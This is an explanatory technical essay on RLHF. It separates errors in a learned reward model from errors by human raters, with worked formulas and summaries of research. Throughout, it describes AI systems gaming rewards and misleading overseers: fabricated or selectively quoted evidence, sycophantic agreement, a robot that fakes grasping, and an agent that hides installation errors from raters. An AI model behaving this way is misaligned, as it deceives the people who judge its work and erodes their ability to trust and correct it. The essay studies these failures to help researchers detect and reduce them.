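# Telling exploitation of the reward model apart from exploitation of human raters in RLHF

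## How training on human feedback can reward the wrong thing in two ways

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers still rely on it, though it is now only part of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text. The *RLHF Book*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

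Human judgments cost too much to collect for every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number, train a reward model to predict what people would prefer, and use its predictions to train the language model. The language model may earn reward for a bad answer because the reward model mispredicts what people would prefer, or because people themselves would misjudge the answer. Reward rises in both cases, so the two look alike on the training curve. A more accurate reward model would help with the first problem but not the second.

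### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most accounts of RLHF start from InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-3 on these gave a starting policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model choosing its words.)

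Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors ranked answers instead of marking them out of ten because people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought the approach to modern neural networks.

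The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of a next word. To get from pairs to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the formula gives the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons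 can identify only reward differences. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

In the last step the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this loop. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it, none of which carried a human label. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes has a second term:

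average reward − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason concerns reward model errors. A wrong answer that persuades people may closely resemble the starting policy's usual answers, in which case the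 penalty offers little protection.

The policy that maximizes this expression gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7.4. The effect is the same whether the answer got that point by being good, by triggering a fault in the reward model, or by having a feature that raters like too much.

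Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This also moves the output away from the starting policy, and many papers give the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is close when every single answer is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large. According to Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than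 best-of-n does. The same KL divergence under the two methods therefore need not mean the same pressure on the reward model.

### Three scores and two gaps

Three scores are in play for any answer.

True quality, written R*, is how good the answer is by the standard the developers care about. For a computer program, that could be whether it passes a full set of tests.

The rater score, R_human, is the judgment people give under their real limits of time, knowledge and information. These limits can be ordinary. For example, Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors were not the customers who wrote the prompts, so a contractor could misread what a customer wanted.

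The training reward, R_train, is the score the policy learns to raise. It usually comes from the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use the same three scores in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The distance between what training rewards and what developers want then splits in two:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

The first bracket is reward-model error and the second is rater error. The equation holds for any three numbers, because it only adds R_human and subtracts it again, so it explains nothing by itself. It is useful because the two errors have to be measured differently. Measuring reward-model error requires people to judge the answers that the reward model scored, while measuring rater error requires a standard better than those people's judgments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues,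 2026) makes a similar split outside classic RLHF, separating an automatic grader's mistakes from gaps in the written rubric it applies.

The subtraction makes sense only if the three scores share a scale. A rater's "approve" cannot be subtracted from a raw reward of 2.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not set a zero point for rewards. One workable scale is the percentage of answers approved. For R* this is the percentage that are correct. For the reward model, it is the percentage that score above a chosen cut-off. The cut-off has to be chosen on ordinary answers before policy training begins and then kept fixed, because anyone who could move it later could make reward-model error any size. Another scale is the percentage of answers that beat a fixed reference answer, which is calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward model and comes from a vote for the raters.

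In this invented example, which uses the first scale, a model answers the same 100 questions before and after RLHF. "Fresh raters" are people who judge these particular answers, whereas the reward model was trained on stored labels.

| Invented figures, out of 100 answers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model approves (R_train) | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Fresh raters approve (R_human) | 58 | 70 | +12 |
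| Correct (R*) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reward-model error | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| Rater error | 8 | 20 | +12 |
| Total gap | 10 | 30 | +20 |

The model has not improved, but the total gap has grown from 10 points to 30. Reward-model error accounts for 8 of the 20 added points and rater error for 12. If a team didn't have the row for correct answers, it would see human approval rise from 58 to 70 and report that the model had improved and that the reward model's scores had become somewhat too high. Without the row for fresh raters, it would see a 30-point gap and might well blame all of it on the reward model. It might then spend its money on a larger reward model, which could not reduce the 20 points of rater error.

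### What the averages hide

Even with all three rows of the table filled in, at least two very different sets of answers fit the figures after training (80, 70 and 50). Both sets below are again invented.

| Invented figures, after training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved by both | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, approved by both | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong, approved by the reward model only | 10 | 30 |
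| Wrong, approved by raters only | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong, rejected by both | 20 | 0 |

In both cases, the reward model approves 80 answers, raters approve 70, and 50 are correct, so the averages give 10 points of reward-model error and 20 points of rater error. In Case A, the reward model and the raters both approve the same 20 wrong answers. In Case B, the raters approve 20 wrong answers, but the reward model rejects all of them, so the policy gets no reward for them.

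Some errors have cancelled out. When raters approve a wrong answer and the reward model rejects it, the rater error is +1 and the reward-model error is −1, so they sum to zero. Case B has 20 such answers. They offset 20 of the 30 on which the reward model was too generous, leaving an average of 10.

Each judge's false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) does not distinguish the two cases either. In both, raters accept 20 of the 50 wrong answers and the reward model accepts 30. Only a table that records all three verdicts on each answer can distinguish the cases.

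The difference matters for what developers do next. If they could replace the reward model with a perfect copy of the raters, the policy in Case A would lose its reward for 10 wrong answers and keep it for 20. In Case B, it would lose its reward for 30 wrong answers and start to receive it for 20 other wrong answers that had earned nothing before. Case B is extreme, because a reward model trained on people's choices will usually share some of their mistakes. How many it shares has to be measured and can't be worked out from the averages.

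Item-by-item tables also require several people to judge each answer, because one rater's vote is a noisy measure of R_human. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If one rater rejects an answer that the reward model approves, the reward model may still have correctly predicted what most raters would say.

### Fooling the reward model, and fooling everyone

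Stiennon and colleagues produced clear examples of answers that fool only the reward model. They deliberately overtrained policies against an early reward model and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but with more, people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were negatively correlated. One Reddit post came from a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overtrained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended, after some swearing, in "pls". Many of its other summaries followed the same pattern, including the misspelling. People can see what is wrong with such a text without expert knowledge or extra time.

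Researchers call this overoptimization, which means continuing to train after increases in the reward stop improving what the reward is meant to measure. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind, whereas an overoptimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect the goal. Lambert's examples are a model that repeats rare words because they happen to raise the reward and a model that gives long, confident answers that help no more than short ones. The first probably exploits the reward model and the second human raters, since raters would be unlikely to approve a string of rare words but might well approve a confident answer.

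Answers that fool both the reward model and human raters look more credible than those that fool only the reward model. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. After RLHF, some answers picked the wrong option and defended it with evidence that the model had made up or quoted selectively. These arguments were fluent and appeared to rest on the text. A rater with time to go back through the whole passage could catch the error, but three minutes is a short time to check about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

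Through the reward model, a policy can learn to mislead people it has no contact with. Suppose raters tend to approve answers that cite evidence and seldom check the citations. Their labels then favor cited evidence, real or not, and an accurate reward model learns the same preference because it is trained to predict the labels. The policy tries many answers, the ones with citations score higher, and it produces more of them. New raters then approve these answers for the same reason the old ones did. This is inherited error, a rater error that the reward model has learned faithfully from the labels. It can occur even when reward-model error is zero, and the more accurately the reward model copies its raters, the more of their errors it passes on.

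*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports an early case in language models. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues had wanted real summaries, and they concluded that the raters had been judging something else, perhaps because copying is quick to check for. The raters judged fresh output from the current policy throughout training, which is the standard fix for a reward model that no longer matches its raters' judgments. It did not help here, as one would expect if the problem lay with the raters.

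The case also shows that whether raters made a mistake depends on the choice of R*. Copied sentences are usually true to the source, and when Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of them accurate. The raters chose rather well if R* measures only accuracy, but they erred if R* calls for a summary in the model's own words. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues worked on the same Reddit task, using their own judgment as the standard and monitoring how often raters agreed with it. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also checked the reward model against the raters, so they had a measurement for each bracket of the identity.

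Either failure can occur without the developer or the model intending it. Best-of-n sampling shows this clearly because it leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose that one answer in 100 cites a source that does not exist, and that the reward model scores such answers above all others. A single draw then produces a false citation 1% of the time, while the best of 100 draws produces one 63% of the time. The increase comes entirely from selecting on a flawed score. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection and writes the result into the model's parameters. A model could in principle also work out what its raters miss and deliberately exploit it, but a high reward-model error or rater error is not evidence that it has done so.

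### The robot hand and the second source of overoptimization

Both failures are as old as the method. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The clips looked like successes to the raters, so even a reward model that perfectly predicted their choices would have rewarded the behavior. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

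Christiano and colleagues also report a failure caused by the reward model, in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The comparisons came from the game's real score, so there was no human rater to deceive, and the fault lay entirely in what the reward model learned from correct labels. Collecting comparisons throughout training, as the agent's behavior changed, fixed the problem. It would not have helped with the robot hand, because raters would have misjudged new clips from the same camera in the same way.

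Five years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) stated the distinction explicitly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the best-known measurement of the effect. They studied overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the reward model and the labels. Their limitations section describes "another source of overoptimization due to mismatch between the ground truth labels" and what people actually intend. Their example is raters who choose options that only appear to match their intent, and a footnote points to the robot hand, which they describe as seeming to grasp a ball. They say the main limitation of their work is that their setup does not capture this second source. A large reward model replaced the human raters and its scores were treated as the truth, so R_human equals R* and rater error is zero by construction.

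## What theory predicts for each kind of error

Gao and colleagues also give a short calculation about choosing answers by a noisy score. They apply it only to reward-model error, but it extends easily to both kinds of error.

### Choosing by a noisy score

If the training reward equals true quality plus random noise, the answers with the highest rewards include some that are very good and some whose rewards were raised by noise. On average, their quality is therefore lower than their rewards. People who top one exam tend to do less well on the next for the same reason. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

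For quality X, noise Z and a score equal to X + Z, they prove that

average X at a given score = mean of X + (score − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. The fraction at the end is the share of any extra score that reflects quality. If noise and quality have equal variance, that share is half.

In their setup, X was the gold reward model's score, so Z contained only reward-model error. If X is true quality instead, the noise is the sum of both errors, and the fraction becomes

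Var(R*) / (Var(R*) + Var(rater error) + Var(reward-model error))

If true quality has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.25, each extra unit of training reward brings 1/1.5, or two thirds of a unit, of true quality. The remaining third splits evenly between the two errors. Unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model would remove reward-model error and raise true quality's share to 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is the most that collecting comparisons can achieve.

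The table below applies the same variances to best-of-16, which on average picks an answer about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean reward.

| Illustrative average gain from best-of-16 | Both errors present | No reward-model error |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 2.16 | 1.97 |
| Rater score | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| True quality | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| Reward-model error | 0.36 | 0 |
| Rater error | 0.36 | 0.39 |

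Removing reward-model error improves the chosen answers but slightly increases their rater error. Raters' mistakes then account for more of the differences between rewards, so selection acts on them more strongly.

Perfect raters with the old reward model would also give a fraction of 0.8, because the formula treats the two errors alike. The remedies differ, though. For instance, averaging several reward models can help only with mistakes that the models don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines which part of a learned evaluator's error remains after averaging. If all the models learned from the same labels, the error they inherited from those labels should remain.

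### When the errors are not independent noise

The formula requires that quality be normally distributed, that noise be either normally distributed or confined to a very narrow range, and that the two be independent. The two-error version also requires the errors to be independent of each other. Under these assumptions, average true quality can only rise with the training reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score eventually fell, so something else must have caused the drop. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

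Rater error could produce a similar downturn. If the distributions stay normal but independence fails, the fraction becomes the covariance of true quality and training reward, divided by the variance of the training reward. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Raters might overrate bad answers more than good ones, perhaps because invented evidence can be tidier than real evidence. If this tendency is strong enough, the covariance is negative and selecting for reward makes answers worse, even if the reward model reproduces the raters' judgments perfectly. A fall in true quality therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault.

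Independence is also doubtful for the reward model's own errors. A good predictor's estimates stay close to the average when the evidence is weak. On answers like those in its training data, each extra unit of training reward from a perfectly calibrated reward model would correspond, on average, to one extra unit of rater score, even though individual predictions would still contain errors. This protection weakens as the policy's answers become less like the training data. Reward-model training does not correct rater error in this way, because it never compares the raters' judgments with true quality.

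The distribution of the error also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use a single error term for every difference between reward and true quality, including those caused by human biases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the highest rewards come almost entirely from error. As the reward cut-off for selecting answers rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average without selection.

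A KL penalty does not rule this out. If a policy produces answers with rewards above some huge value t, but only a fraction c/t of the time, these answers add at least about c to the average reward however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. With independent, light-tailed errors and no upper limit on quality, theory instead predicts that true quality can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, so they suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the downturn in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

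One of their examples shows how little dependence between error and quality it takes for selection to fail. True quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Error is zero for answers more than one unit from the mean, and normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for the mediocre answers in between. The average error is zero at every level of quality, so the score, which is quality plus error, is unbiased. But about one answer in 800 is mediocre and still scores at least 6 because of a large positive error. Strong selection picks almost only these answers, because just one in a billion is good enough to score that high without error.

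### How a bias in the labels reaches the policy

Raters may also be consistently biased in one direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces one such bias, toward sycophancy, from the labels to the trained policy. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The paper considers prompts that convey a false belief, such as a question from someone who thinks that unused muscle turns into fat, and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

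Their first theorem takes the reward as given. Let s be the strength of optimization, equal to 1/β, where β is the constant on the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength itself.) For the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(s × reward)) / average of exp(s × reward)

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting policy's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(s × reward). A similar theorem holds for best-of-n, with a power of each answer's reward rank in place of the exponential.

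For example, suppose the starting policy agrees with the user 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 while corrections earn 0. At s = 1 the policy agrees 40% of the time, and at s = 2 it agrees 65% of the time. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% at s = 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model with firm knowledge of the facts hardly shifts. But strong optimization can still overcome a low starting rate. At s = 5, the policy that started at 1% would agree 60% of the time.

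Under weak optimization, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. Under stronger optimization, rare high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correction in 100 earns 5 and the rest earn 0. The mean gap favors agreement by 0.95, and agreement rises at s = 1. At s = 2 it falls below its starting rate, because the exponential weights the rare correction so heavily.

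Shapira and colleagues then ask where the gap comes from. They define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B, using pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correction. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, B is the average of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), over mixed pairs drawn from the starting policy. If P is 60% for every pair, B is about 0.41.

The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win is a poor substitute for B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the few large losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

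If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the mean reward gap of an ideal reward model equals B. Under the formula, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Averaging the reward differences over mixed pairs gives the mean gap, and averaging the log-odds over the same pairs gives B.

The bias therefore remains even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. With 100 comparisons of the same pair, an estimate of a 60% preference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, but the estimate still centers on 60%. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't change the raters' preference, so any error that remains after a perfect fit is inherited error.

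Real reward models do not fit perfectly. Shapira and colleagues' fifth theorem allows for this:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' actual probability of preferring agreement and the probability that the reward model implies. All these probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. The inequality compares the raters' bias with the reward model's approximation error. With B at 0.41 and δ at 0.2, the gap is guaranteed to be positive if ε is below about 6.5 percentage points. With δ at 0.05, ε must be below about 2 points. If ε is larger, the gap may still be positive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

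The same reasoning also gives an upper limit of B + ε / (δ(1 − δ)). A reward model with a large enough error could therefore favor agreement even if its raters had no bias. Shapira and colleagues found positive gaps in public reward models, but identifying which error caused a gap also requires the raters' probabilities. Even a positive B may not reflect a preference for agreement itself, since raters might prefer an agreeing answer for its tone or clarity.

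The results have other limits. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers whose pairwise preferences no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. For these answers, B is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. Their account of the full path from labels to policy also assumes unlimited data and exact optimization. The proof of the fifth theorem needs neither assumption because it uses only the distance ε, so the inequality also holds for a reward model trained on limited data.

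They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is one point. To apply it, developers need a reliable detector of agreement and must know which prompts contain a false belief. The preference labels do not supply the latter, which is information about true quality.

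### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study rater error that arises when raters don't see everything the AI did. For example, an agent can run many commands while the rater reads only a log. In their model, raters form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, calculate the expected value under those beliefs, and choose between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

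Lang and colleagues write J for the average true value of a policy's behavior and J_obs for the average value it appears to have. These correspond to true quality and rater score. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favors the policy with the highest J_obs, provided that the same events always produce the same log. Reward-model error is then zero, so any failure comes from the raters. Gao and colleagues' setup is the reverse, with zero rater error.

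Overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and underestimation error is the amount by which apparent value falls below it. Each is zero when the difference goes the other way. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than those of the reference policy. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which keeps the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

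The main theorem says that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one. The preferred policy has a higher apparent value (J_obs) and a lower true value (J), so the difference J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals average overestimation error minus average underestimation error, so overestimation must have risen (deceptive inflation), underestimation must have fallen (overjustification), or both.

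In one example, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on it. The drivers are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts one more point. If the log shows only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

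| Agent's policy | True value (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When attempts succeed 50% of the time, logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the rater. A hidden failure has a true value of −5. The rater sees only the drivers' success message and gives equal weight to a hidden failure and a harmless stop, which is worth 1, so the rater's estimate is −2. That overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and since half of all attempts fail, the policy's average overestimation error is 1.5. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation, unless the rater's suspicion of a hidden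 failure exceeds 5/6.

Making the rater more suspicious does not always fix the problem. If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a rater with 90% suspicion thinks the short log is probably a cover-up. RLHF then selects the policy that attempts the installation and logs the likely failure. This is overjustification, because the agent loses 3.5 points of true value to show that it is hiding nothing.

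A learning algorithm that took the raters' limited view into account could do better, but Lang and colleagues prove that several reward functions may still fit the labels equally well, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so the labels fix only a weighted average of the rewards for these two outcomes. A very high reward for success with messages off would fit the labels equally well, and it would encourage the agent to turn them off. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a worse policy, modeling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, because the labels there still left the reward ambiguous.

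The theory assumes a single rater with fixed preferences and well-defined beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider their model of human choice optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those the theory predicts.

### What fresh labels can repair

Gao and colleagues estimate how much developers gain by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels for the current policy's answers. They measure the distance d that a policy has moved as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Their fitted curve for the gold score under reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants from the fit and β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

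Now suppose that k rounds of training, each with a newly trained reward model, split the distance into k equal steps. Each step contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they give

final gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Dividing the training into k rounds therefore adds β × d × log k, so each doubling of k adds about 0.69 × β × d. The α term stays the same. Gao and colleagues connect that term with regressional Goodhart, so on their account relabeling does not change the loss from selecting on noise.

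The derivation assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up. It also cannot hold for very large k, where it would predict an unlimited gain. Many rounds mean many very short steps, and the fitted curve is unreliable at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of relabeling with a simulated rater. Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained. The most reliable method returned the policy to its starting point each round and trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Continuing from the latest policy is closer to what the formula describes, but it worked worst because policies that had overoptimized early seldom recovered.

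In both papers a gold reward model supplies the labels, so the formula and the test concern the rater score. Fresh labels from human raters correct the reward model but repeat the raters' mistakes, as they would have in the robot hand example. Relabeling can even lower true quality. Suppose an early reward model in the CUDA example had failed to learn that raters prefer logs without error messages, so the agent logged its errors. Fresh labels from raters with 50% suspicion would correct the reward model, which would then train the agent to hide errors. Apparent value would rise from 3.5 to 4.5, while true value would fall from 3.5 to 3.0.

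Fresh labels could reduce rater error if the raters changed between rounds. Raters who discovered the trick and became more than 83% suspicious would start to label against it. In Lang and colleagues' model, an ideally rational rater who knew exactly which policy had produced the logs would judge that policy's average value correctly, though they call this case unrealistic. Any improvement would come from what the raters had learned, which Gao and colleagues' formula does not include.

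## Experiments in which a model plays the rater

To measure overoptimization, researchers must score answers at many points during training, and the differences they look for are often small. Paying people for that many judgments is expensive, so most measurements come from simulations. A large reward model replaces the human raters and labels pairs of answers. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, and researchers optimize a policy against the smaller one. They can then score the policy's answers with the large model, without paying raters, to see where the policy stops improving by that model's standard.

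### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took their gold reward model from the InstructGPT project, where Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on human comparisons. It has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts and counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They set aside 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train smaller reward models, which they call proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

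The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), has a simpler counterpart for best-of-n, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). A proxy with the same α and half the β would therefore reach twice the peak gold score, at four times the KL divergence.

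Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their curves are more useful for predicting the gold score than for predicting how much the proxy will overrate the answers.

Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, so the improvement came entirely from a smaller β. More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably.

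The size of the policy mattered less. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

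In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) later calculated the highest reward any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n again made better use of KL divergence, coming close to this limit on a safety task and a summarization task, while three common training methods fell well short.

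The KL penalty didn't help in Gao and colleagues' runs either. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at each KL divergence stayed the same. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What the gold model gets wrong

This design treats the gold score as the truth, so it counts rater error as zero whatever faults the gold model has. One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows such a fault. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among n answers.

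| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as swirling air full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is a clear case of reward-model error, because the proxy scores it far above the sponge and the gold model scores it far below. But the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, even though a sponge is the usual answer to the riddle. If the gold model stands for a human rater, the pothole has misled that rater too. The simulation records the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

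Results on single questions are noisy, and Gao and colleagues note that the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions. Still, the example suggests that rater error in the whole experiment is unknown rather than zero. The gold model can make mistakes, the curves show its scores, and nobody measured the difference between those scores and true quality. This reading leaves the findings about the proxy unchanged.

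### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one and test it with larger models. They start from a simplified world in which the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold score over the starting policy can't exceed

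σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels give no reason to expect anything but an average score from any other answer. A policy can at most find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

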